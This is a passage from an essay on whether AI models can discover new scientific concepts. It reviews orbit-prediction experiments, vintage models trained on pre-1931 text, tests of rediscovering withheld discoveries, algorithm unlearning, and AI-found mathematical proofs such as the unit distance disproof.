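| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m<sub>2</sub>) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m<sub>1</sub>)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m<sub>1</sub>) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e<sup>m<sub>2</sub></sup>)) |

Three of the five formulas don't include the distance. The search program always returns some formula, so these strange expressions suggest that the predictions followed no single law. The test was fair, because the same program found Newton's law in all five samples when it was applied to a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

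Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure partly to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The network had to learn from scratch which intervals were neighbours, and learned this only roughly, so it could not work out distances accurately.

Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead and varied how many past positions the network could see. With 100 positions, its hidden states encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two, they encoded the force almost perfectly. The reason is that, over a short time step Δt,

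next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt<sup>2</sup>.

A network given only two positions on an orbit cannot fit an ellipse to them, so it has to compute the acceleration, and with it the force. The network given more positions predicted orbits better, so nothing in the training favoured Newton's laws over Kepler's. The researchers chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws, and they found the force in the network's hidden states because they knew to look for it.

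These experiments support Zahavy's claim that good predictions need not lead to the underlying law. They also raise a problem for his remedy, because the network learned from a simulated physical world, without text, and still did not learn the law. Zahavy could reply that the network only received observations and could not intervene.

We can infer little from these results about large general models, whose training text includes Newton's law many times. Vafa and colleagues did run a small test on three of them, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of those times, labelled only as an "outcome", and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. These models could certainly have stated Newton's law if asked, so they failed to recognise where a familiar concept applied. All three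 are well behind today's best models. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says the team was asking only whether such systems had made the leap "so far", not whether they ever could.

### Good students who don't ask questions

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a related complaint in a 2025 essay, *The Einstein AI model*. Wolf had been an excellent student who could predict exam questions, and was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher who struggled to question what he had read in books. He thinks language models have the same weakness and calls them "yes-men on servers". He argues that a scientific revolution needs someone to ask "What if everyone is wrong about this?", as Copernicus did about the earth, whereas the usual tests of AI consist of difficult questions that already have answers. Wolf compares even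 AlphaGo's move 37 to a top student's answer, since the rules of Go had already defined the problem, and thinks the equivalent of Einstein's achievement would be to invent a game as good as Go.

Zahavy says that models are incapable of this, whereas Wolf says that developers have trained them to be obedient and would need to find a way to reward them for doubting what they have learned. In the first section's terms, Wolf is describing a limit set by habit. One of his supporting claims, that models had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts, is out of date. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture in May 2026 with tools from number theory that nobody had thought to apply to it. Jeannot still considers it unproven that AI can bring about a paradigm shift, and Wolf had predicted elegant proofs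 but didn't count them as revolutions.

A prompt can easily tell a model to question every assumption in a textbook. But if only one assumption in 10,000 is wrong in a way that matters, the model will raise 9,999 useless doubts for every valuable one, and it will then face Einstein's problem of judging which to pursue. Because of the verifier gap, developers cannot easily reward that judgement in training. Wolf suggests measuring it with discoveries that people have already made but the model has not read about.

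## Models tested on discoveries withheld from their training

Several groups have run experiments based on Wolf's suggestion. They keep a discovery out of a model's training, give the model the evidence that led people to it, and test whether the model makes the same discovery. The testers already know that the problem has a solution and can recognise it. This avoids much of the verifier gap, since nobody has to judge the worth of a concept that is new to everyone.

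### The Einstein test

In 2026, researchers proposed detailed rules for such an experiment, which they call the *Einstein test*. A committee of experts chooses a breakthrough, such as special relativity, and collects everything people knew before it. The AI system may learn only from this collection. The testers then describe the problem scientists faced at the time, without highlighting facts whose importance became clear only in hindsight.

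The system can also ask for experimental results, which a team of assistants supplies if scientists of the period had them or could have obtained them. If not, the system can design a different experiment, which the assistants must carry out. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better. The proposal does not specify how much time the system gets or how many breakthroughs it must reproduce. The tests run so far follow only some of these rules.

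In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The 1911 cutoff makes this a poor test of Zahavy's argument, because Einstein had already published the equivalence principle in a 1907 review article. A model that had read the article would start with the idea that Zahavy considers out of reach. It would still have to find the right equations, but Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly do that. Testing whether a model could arrive at the equivalence principle itself would require training text that ends before the review appeared.

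### Models of the nineteenth century

TimeCapsule has the earliest cutoff of the vintage models covered here. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026, *TimeCapsule*) trained its 1.2 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 136,302 documents from 1800 to 1875, then tested it on things that did not yet exist. Prompted about an airplane, it produced a garbled passage about a useless "airpump". Its passage about a computer described a diseased lung, and the one about the internet included the words "the sea is its great enemy".

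Grigorian and Yaghoobian interpret these answers as repairs, in which the model rebuilds an unknown concept from Victorian materials. They suggest that "computer" led to calculation, then to statistics of births and deaths, and then to disease. But they report no test of this path, and a small model could produce the same text by drifting off topic. In 1875, a computer was a person who did calculations, and the passage about the lung doesn't mention any. The answers are good evidence that the model lacks the modern concepts, but not that it constructed others in their place. The model also had no chance to discover anything, because it received only the words and none of the facts that led people to build the machines.

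Michael Hla's GPT-1900 came closer to a real test. Hla removed anything later than 1899 from a collection of old texts, trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model on about 22 billion tokens of what remained, and gave it prompts about physics. Some answers came close to modern ideas about light and gravity, but the model tended to fall back on classical terms. Hla doubts how much the close answers mean, partly because a modern model judged them.

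Hindsight is a serious problem in judging a model's answers. A modern judge already knows about quantum theory, so may mistake a vague remark about light for the beginning of it. A model that had the concept of light quanta could use it to work out, for example, why a brighter lamp of the same colour releases more electrons from a metal but does not give each of them more energy. One promising sentence doesn't show that a model can do this.

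GPT-1900 was also a weak model. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compared several vintage models on ARC, a collection of multiple-choice questions from school science tests. Most questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25% right.

| Model | Text ends in | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 30.3% | 22.0% |
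| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

On the harder questions, TimeCapsule and GPT-1900 did no better than guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the tests assume some modern knowledge. Even so, a model that does poorly on science questions for schoolchildren was unlikely to reinvent physics, wherever its concepts came from.

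### talkie

The largest model in the table, talkie, learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Levine and colleagues hope that later versions can be tested on inventions such as the helicopter, which Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935, or on Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

Their first experiment of this kind tested whether a model that had never read about digital computers could learn to program one. They showed vintage models a few functions written in Python, a modern programming language, and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The vintage models solved some problems, and their results improved slowly with model size, but models trained on the web did far better. Every correct solution from the vintage models was either a single simple line or a small change to an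 example.

In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "hfy". Asked to write the decoding function, talkie copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model with 100 attempts could also make that change by luck. People had been reversing ciphers of this kind for centuries before 1930, so talkie only had to learn how to express the idea in a new notation.

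To find out how much the old text limited talkie's performance, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation on text from the web. The two did about equally well on basic language and number tasks, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. About half of that gap disappeared when the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930.

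They suspect that poor scans account for some of the rest. All the text comes from paper, and the usual programs for converting scans into text make many mistakes. In one comparison, a model trained on their output learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on copies typed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer programs based on AI read old pages more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which would spoil the experiment.

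The old text may also contain too little relevant material. Scientific papers from the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text, although its books include other science. TypewriterLM and talkie learned mainly from English text, while Einstein and Planck published in German and Poincaré in French. A model trained only on English text up to 1904 would therefore lack much of what Einstein had read.

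As a result, talkie does worse than modern models on questions about its own period. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), which tests how well models represent the past, the version of talkie trained for conversation scored 22.6, while the modern model Kimi K3 scored 94.4. Before its conversational training, however, talkie was the best of the models on a different measure, giving high probability to authentic answers from the period.

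Levine and colleagues planned to release a model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) in the summer of 2026. They also estimated that enough historical text survives to train one comparable to the original ChatGPT. But *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, September 2026) still described talkie as one of the largest vintage models. Either model would be far less capable than the models that now prove theorems.

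### How later knowledge gets in

Telling a capable modern model to ignore everything after 1904 would be much cheaper, but Yakura and colleagues cite evidence that this is unreliable, especially when the later knowledge is only causally connected to the question. A model told to forget relativity might still favour the experiments that textbooks now describe as leading to it.

Training a model from scratch on old text does not fully solve the problem, because archives contain later additions. A library may have misdated an old book, or an editor may have added an introduction decades after the author's death. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and editors' credits from their texts, and still warn that they cannot guarantee a clean collection. They report that a version of TimeCapsule trained on London texts sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". Grigorian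 and Yaghoobian had checked that no year after 1875 appears in their collection, but that check would miss a phrase like this because it contains no year.

talkie has leaks too, although Levine and colleagues filtered its training text for anachronisms. It can say that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and name some of the laws he signed. It also knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This matters for the Python experiment. Someone who mentions the United Nations was probably writing in the 1940s or later, when the first electronic computers were also in the news.

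Researchers can check a cutoff by measuring how much a model is surprised by descriptions of dated events. The measure is

surprise = −log<sub>2</sub>(probability of the description) / length in bytes.

If a model gives a 40-byte description a probability of 2<sup>−48</sup>, for instance, the surprise is 48/40 = 1.2 bits per byte. Levine and colleagues measured this for nearly 5,000 events and found that talkie's surprise rises after 1930, particularly for the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise for vintage models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, while a modern Llama model's surprise stayed fairly flat. These averages confirm that most information about later events is missing from the vintage models' training data. However, a single footnote stating the withheld idea would be enough to ruin a test, and the averages could easily fail to reveal it.

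Teaching a vintage model to hold a conversation can introduce more modern influences. Levine and colleagues began with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score talkie's answers during reinforcement learning, and finally trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, a smaller version of talkie wrote in the style of internet lists. Claude could also have given modern explanations higher scores.

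Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this by building every training answer for TypewriterLM from a passage written before 1914. An answer could use only words from the passage and a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude Opus still wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, though people checked them. A word filter also cannot detect a modern idea expressed in old words. Einstein's definition of synchronous clocks would pass, since every word in it was in use in 1904.

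### Making a model forget an algorithm

Another approach is to remove one piece of knowledge from a modern model. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this with 20 standard algorithms in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* They used three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and made a separate version for each algorithm.

They first trained the model to decline questions about the algorithm. They then used reinforcement learning, scoring an answer 1 if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. They also trained the model on unrelated maths and programming questions to preserve its other abilities. To test the unlearning, they asked new questions about the algorithm and used another model to check the answers and written reasoning for any sign of it. On average, between 90% and 96% of the answers revealed nothing.

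The model then received a programming problem that only a fast enough method could solve within the time limit. It could run code, and after a failed attempt it received comments from a copy of itself. Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm with no hint, 128 with a hint about the general approach, and 128 with the steps explained in words. The table gives some of the results for Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

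| Algorithm and its purpose | Answers revealing nothing | Solved without a hint | With a general hint | With the steps explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huffman: find the shortest code for a set of symbols | 98.3% | 93.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Dijkstra: find the shortest routes in a network | 72.1% | 55.5% | 70.3% | 85.9% |
| Euclid: find the largest common divisor | 100% | 37.5% | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| Moore: find the winner of a majority vote | 97.4% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
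| Strassen: multiply tables of numbers with fewer steps | 100% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Average of all 20 | 96.0% | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |

Gemma-4-12B did slightly better than this without hints, at 35.2%, and a Qwen model that does not reason at length reached only 6.6%. All three models failed on nine of the 20 algorithms when they had no hint.

Moore's algorithm is the most surprising of these because it is so simple. Suppose one candidate has more than half the votes, and a program has to find the winner by reading the votes once while remembering only one name and one number. It starts with the first name and a count of 1. Each further vote for that name adds 1, and each vote for anyone else subtracts 1. When the count is zero, the program switches to the name on the next vote and sets the count to 1. For the votes A, B, A, C, A, the count goes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and the program correctly ends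 on A. The method works because each vote for someone else can cancel only one vote for the winner, who has more votes than everyone else together.

A programmer could write this in a few lines, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking did so every time someone explained the steps. But without a hint, the three models failed in all 384 attempts.

The successes are harder to interpret, since a model that has learned not to talk about an algorithm may still be able to use it. Zhao and colleagues present a run in which a model reaches Dijkstra's algorithm over 11 rounds of trial and error, but the unlearning suppressed Dijkstra's least in all three models. Huffman's algorithm is a better case because the answers contained almost no trace of it, though the same doubt applies.

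Zhao and colleagues say that some knowledge probably survives unlearning, so they treat the success rates as a rough upper limit on the models' ability to invent such algorithms. But the rates could understate that ability if unlearning also damaged the models' general abilities. Gemma's score on a set of competition maths problems fell from 82.2% to 45.6% after it unlearned one algorithm, so its failure to recover that algorithm may partly reflect general damage. Qwen3-4B-Thinking also failed, although its score fell only from 81.3% to 78.9%.

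The prompts also gave the models hints. One specified an algorithm that finds shortest routes in a number of steps proportional to the square of the network's size, whereas Dijkstra had no assurance that a method that fast existed. Feedback from a second model raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average from 20.5% to 30.1%, and a stronger model's comments raised it to 36.6%, but the number of different algorithms recovered stayed at ten.

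In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues left the models' knowledge intact and only prevented them from writing the algorithm's name. Across four models, including two with about 30 billion parameters, the success rate fell by an average of 23 percentage points, while general reasoning scores stayed about the same. A name can therefore help a model retrieve a method it already has, much as number words help people keep track of exact quantities, so some failures after unlearning may come from losing the name rather than the method.

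### Disguising a famous discovery

A simpler option is to change all the names in a historical episode so that a modern model does not recognise it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes such a test with a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model. The model had to decide which of two competing accounts of some evidence was a reinterpretation, and guessing would be right half the time. Three episodes were historical and two were invented.

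| Episode | With the real names | With the names changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% |

The model did well when it could recognise the episode and no better than chance when it could not, which suggests that it was remembering the outcome. But changing the names also lowered its score on invented episodes, which it could not have read about, so the change must remove useful meaning as well as clues to which episode is being described.

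Relativity was the exception because the disguise failed. The expression (1 − v²)<sup>−1/2</sup>, where v is speed as a fraction of the speed of light, is so closely tied to Einstein's theory that the model recognised it even with the symbols renamed. Disguising a discovery in physics would therefore require disguising the mathematics too.

### Problems from recent papers

Testers can avoid old books and unlearning by using research that appeared after a model's training ended. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) used 1,214 papers accepted by a leading AI conference in 2025. One model turned each abstract into a problem statement without the solution. Another model then proposed a solution and revised it in response to criticism, without searching the web.

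The best of the three models that Mishra and colleagues tested produced a feasible and complete solution to more than 70% of the problems, according to a model acting as judge. The other two did so for 31% to 44%. Even the best model's proposal matched the published solution at most 19% of the time. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the models were solving the problems rather than recalling answers.

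A low rate of matches is evidence against simple memory, but nobody built or tested the other proposals, so it is unclear whether they were solutions. In a smaller study, 20 AI researchers compared the model's proposals with the published solutions to newer problems. Excluding ties, they thought the model's proposal would solve the problem better in 73.5% of comparisons and found it more original in 65.2%. However, the researchers often disagreed, and a plan can look better than a published method if nobody has tried to make it work.

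In one test, two models independently proposed the published idea of storing hierarchical information in a curved space. In another, the problem was to speed up AI agents that carry out one step after another. The published solution borrowed a technique from computer processors, which start on a likely next step before they know whether they will need it. The models instead suggested routine improvements, such as storing earlier results. Mishra and colleagues take such misses as a sign that models cannot carry ideas between distant fields. This may have been true of those models, but the 2026 geometry result that used number theory shows that it is not a general limit.

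Newer models have matched human findings much better when they could run experiments. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave the research questions of three papers on neural networks to groups of six AI agents, built on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The agents had the materials for the experiments but could not access the web or the papers' findings. Before the runs, the researchers had divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts.

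The groups recovered 62.7% of these parts on average. For example, one question was whether a network that had learned a box-pushing puzzle by trial and error plans its moves. The agents recovered 75.8% of that paper's findings, including signs of future moves in the network's internal numbers, but they missed the finding that the network plans in both directions. On a question about how networks store information over time, they recovered only 41.9%.

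That first paper dates from 2025 and the agents used newer models, which may have been trained on it. But memory alone can't explain the result, because another system, AI Scientist-v2, recovered at most 19.2% of the paper's findings with the same models and the same amount of experiment time. The difference came from how the work was organised. In the more successful system, agents chose their own directions, had to stay with them for a minimum period, and regularly stopped to consider whether a human researcher would find the work important. When the researchers removed the last two rules, the score on the puzzle question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%.

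This is strong evidence that a model's failure to find something may reflect habit or a poor search, since the concepts available to these models did not change. Du and Chung observe that agents without such rules tend to drift towards easier questions. They also ran two projects with no published answer, and some of the results closely matched papers that appeared after the models' training ended.

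*InquiTree* (2026) reports that agents did worse on papers published after their training data ended than on earlier ones, so exposure to a paper can raise a score. A late publication date does not always prevent such exposure, however. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) is a collection of mathematical problems for testing rediscovery. For half of its 110 solved problems, the published solution credits an AI system with the main mathematics. The paper points out that a later model descended from that system may in effect have seen the solution, even if its training text ends before the publication date.

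### What a fair test needs

What a failure tells us depends on how likely the model was to succeed in the first place. Suppose someone thinks the supplied-concepts argument is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, no model can make the withheld discovery. If it is false, a small model might still have only a 2% chance and a very capable one a 60% chance. (These figures are made up.) After a failure by the small model, the probability that the argument is true rises from 50% to

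0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 50.5%.

After a failure by the capable model, the probability rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 71%. The failures of GPT-1900 and talkie are of the first kind, so they should hardly change anyone's mind.

How much a success shows depends more on leakage. If there is a 10% chance that a leak or a hint in the prompt gives the answer away, a success by the small model raises the probability that the argument is false only from 50% to 54%. If that chance is 0.1%, the probability rises to 95%. A test of a weak model therefore has to be exceptionally clean, because otherwise a leak is a more likely explanation for success than a discovery.

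To test fairly whether a model could make Einstein's 1905 discovery of special relativity, researchers would need a much larger model than talkie, trained on German and French as well as English. They would have to write the prompts before seeing any answers and include puzzles that turned out not to matter. Asking how to check that two distant clocks agree would already give away much of Einstein's insight. They could also ask the model the same questions without giving it the crucial evidence. If promising answers appeared just as often, the model would not be getting them from the evidence.

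Judges should not know which condition produced each answer, and they should ask for consequences instead of looking for familiar phrases. For example, light takes different times to travel each way along a moving rod, and a model that had discovered the relativity of simultaneity could explain what this means for the clocks of people riding on the rod. Older physics is enough to show that the times differ, so the test is whether the model draws the right conclusion about the clocks.

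If the model failed, the researchers could offer increasingly strong hints, as Zhao and colleagues did. If it succeeded after simply being asked to question the idea of time, that would suggest habit had held it back. If it needed most of the steps but could then finish by itself, it could probably express the idea but not reach it unaided. If it could not use the concept even after a full explanation, it might lack the means to represent it, or it might be bad at physics. Testing it on equally difficult physics from before 1905 would help distinguish these two explanations.

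If a model succeeded cleanly, Einstein would no longer be evidence that people can do what models cannot, and defenders of premise 4 would need a different example of a thought beyond a model's reach.

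## Whether the mathematical proofs found by AI contain new concepts

A model cannot have read the answer to a problem that nobody had solved, so open problems in mathematics avoid the leaks that spoil tests with old books. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) counts 13 famous problems solved that year, all with AI, compared with about three a year from 2015 to 2025, all without it. But premise 4 of the supplied-concepts argument is about concepts, and a solution to an open problem need not contain a new one.

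### Answers, notions and questions

Around 1830, the French mathematician Évariste Galois worked out which equations can be solved by a formula with roots. To do this, he introduced the *group* of an equation, which consists of the ways to rearrange its solutions without disturbing the algebraic relations among them. Later mathematicians studied groups for their own sake and used them in geometry and physics. Galois had therefore done three things, each of which a mathematician can do without the others: he answered a question that others had posed, introduced a new concept, and enabled other people to pose new questions.

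In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2026) draws a related distinction between two models of mathematical progress. In the "checklist model", mathematics advances when someone solves a problem on a list of important ones. In the "generative encounter model", mathematics is open-ended, and its direction depends partly on human purposes and experience. A proof with no new concepts can be a major advance under the first model but only a minor one under the second.

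In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture was about functions built from polynomials that turn one list of numbers into another. It held that such a function is reversible if it stretches volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, the counterexample has a constant factor of −2, sends several inputs to the same output, and fits into a single social media post. Anyone can check it with ordinary algebra. The result consists only of this formula, which contains no new ideas, although finding it may have required some.

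### Points one unit apart

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid can give many such pairs. The squared distance between two grid points is a sum of two squares, and some numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². A point far from the edge of the grid therefore has 16 neighbours at a distance of √65, eight for each sum, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes that distance 1.

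| Squared distance | Prime factors | Neighbours at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 65 | 5 × 13 | 16 |
| 1,105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 |
| 32,045 | 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 | 64 |

Each new prime doubles the number of neighbours, but the primes get larger and the grid has to grow with them, so each doubling requires adding more points than the last. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. He predicted that, for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n<sup>1+ε</sup> once n is large enough.

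An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. In its construction, each doubling of the number of neighbours multiplies the number of points by the same astronomically large factor. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the proof with an ε of about 6 × 10<sup>−38</sup>, but any fixed ε above zero is enough to disprove the conjecture.

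Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. In this number system, the prime 101 splits into two factors, (10 + i)(10 − i). Mathematicians can enlarge the system by adding other roots, such as √5 and √13, and in a suitable larger system 101 splits into more factors. Erdős kept one number system and used more and more primes, whereas the model's proof keeps the same few primes and uses larger and larger number systems, in which those primes have more and more factors. Larger systems usually bring complications that would cancel the gain, but Golod and Shafarevich showed in the 1960s how to build an endless sequence of systems in which these complications stay limited.

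Nearly all the ingredients were already in print. The main new step was to let the number systems grow without limit in a problem about the flat plane. The *Remarks*, written by nine mathematicians, includes different views of how original this was. Arul Shankar says that the new argument changes the paradigm of Erdős's proof "quite a bit" and credits the model with original and ingenious ideas. Thomas Bloom calls the construction a natural, though far from trivial, generalization of the grid, and thinks some geometers will be disappointed that it brings no powerful new geometric tools.

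The mathematicians' explanations of why people had missed the counterexample have little to do with missing concepts. Most experts believed the conjecture, so few tried to refute it. Will Sawin points out that anyone who replaced Erdős's number system with a single larger one would get exactly Erdős's result again, and would have no reason to try a whole sequence. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited size. He had considered letting them grow, but found this a "very scary dynamic" that often fails. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the right group of experts would have found the counterexample if asked to look for one. If so, mathematicians could express the idea and probably reach it, but they habitually worked on other things.

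Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), reports that the economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considers the result a real conceptual advance, even though he worked on the experiment in which a network predicted orbits without learning Newton's law. Mullainathan thinks the model introduced some new, small abstractions on the way to the answer rather than finding it by brute force. He adds that the model was still bringing together ideas from the mathematical literature, and he does not compare the result to Einstein's leap.

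### How many hints a proof needs

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians were finished, and was relieved to learn that the model had disproved it. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

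To make this difference precise, he suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by roughly

2<sup>k</sup> + t,

where *k* is the number of bits of hints that an expert needs and *t* is the time the expert then takes to finish. The first term appears because an expert without hints could try every possible sequence of them. "Look for a counterexample" might cost only one bit, though Gowers would count it as more because hardly anyone expected the conjecture to be false. Another hint, which Sawin suggested, is to try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes small. Gowers guesses that the whole list is fairly short.

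For comparison, Gowers mentions Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution to a related Erdős problem about the number of different distances among *n* points. Their solution brought unexpected tools into the field, which mathematicians then used to solve many other problems. He suspects that an expert would have needed far more hints to find it. He calls all this wild speculation and doesn't expect AI to stay limited to proofs that require only a few hints.

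Novelty is a matter of degree in Gowers's measure. A surprising idea is one that takes many bits to specify, so a long enough search would find it. Gowers also doubts that anyone could show that people can do something in mathematics that current models cannot do even in principle. He thinks that, at most, people might still do some things much more efficiently.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. There are 78,498 primes below a million, about 130 fewer than the standard estimate. If the hypothesis is true, this error in effect never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to. For a million, that square root is 1,000. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao explained why his field prized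 the problem. He was fairly sure that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas.

Partial results came first. The hypothesis is usually stated as the claim that nearly all the points where a certain function equals zero lie on one line. In August, a research version of Claude increased the proportion of these points proven to lie on the line. According to Scientific American, it had tried 650 ideas that failed, while the people running it offered little more than encouragement. Anthropic credits important earlier work and says Claude's own step was to treat an entire mathematical space together, including parts with opposite signs. TechSpot quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard as saying that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one. He also saw no way to get from there to the full hypothesis.

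In October, OpenAI released a proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis with most of the same consequences. Experts have worked through this proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that it relies on hidden connections between old concepts, though mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It is the best-documented case of a very important AI proof that uses no new concepts.

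Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis in November. Alpöge traces the argument to a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler, related problem. Stepanov counted certain points using a polynomial that equals zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 zeros, so there can be at most 12 such points. If it is zero three times over at each point, as (x − 2)³ is at 2, there can be at most four. This repetition is called *multiplicity*, and mathematicians detect it by differentiating. Whole numbers cannot be differentiated in the usual sense, so it is hard to find anything like multiplicity for them.

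By Alpöge's account, he set the direction. He wanted to combine two very different ideas, one of them already new, that had worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding situation in the real problem. This led him and Claude to *theta lifts*, an established operation that turns one highly symmetric function into another. In a long chain of theta lifts, each lift could serve as one more repetition. Claude suggested using √X lifts for a sum of length X, or a thousand lifts for a sum of length one million. Alpöge presents this suggestion as the line that would astonish other mathematicians. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

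Multiplicity and theta lifts are old concepts, but using a chain of theta lifts to imitate multiplicity is a plausible example of a new intermediate notion. It also seems to be the new connection that Tao had in mind. It is a less direct test of what a model can do alone than the unit distance problem, which OpenAI's model solved without human help after being given the question.

Mathematicians can't yet confirm what else is in the proof. It came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Pagel writes that nobody has read them all. She thinks they almost certainly contain new connections between branches of mathematics, and perhaps new techniques. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician known for his work with Lean, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Within five days, a team at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000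 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide for human readers that lists the published results the proof uses. The guide still accepts thirteen statements from the Lean version without proving them itself.

According to Williams, mathematicians are also studying a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it holds up, they could compare it with the AI's proof to see whether a person and a model needed the same concepts.

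Every definition in a Lean proof can be expanded until only Lean's basic vocabulary is left. On the strict reading of premise 4, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore contains no new concepts, but on that reading Galois created no new concepts either.

### Quantum queries and elliptic curves

Two other results from the autumn of 2026 are easier to classify. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is about the *influence* of a variable, roughly how much the outcome changes when that variable changes. In a majority vote among three people, for instance, each person's vote decides the outcome half the time. According to the conjecture, if a polynomial of low degree always stays between 0 and 1 and isn't nearly constant, at least one of its variables has substantial influence. An ordinary computer can then imitate a quantum computer on most random inputs by repeatedly reading the most influential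 piece of data. So for yes-or-no questions on such inputs, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary one.

The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture with an AI system in early November. People had already defined influence, connected it with quantum computers and stated exactly what needed proving, so the result at least answers their question.

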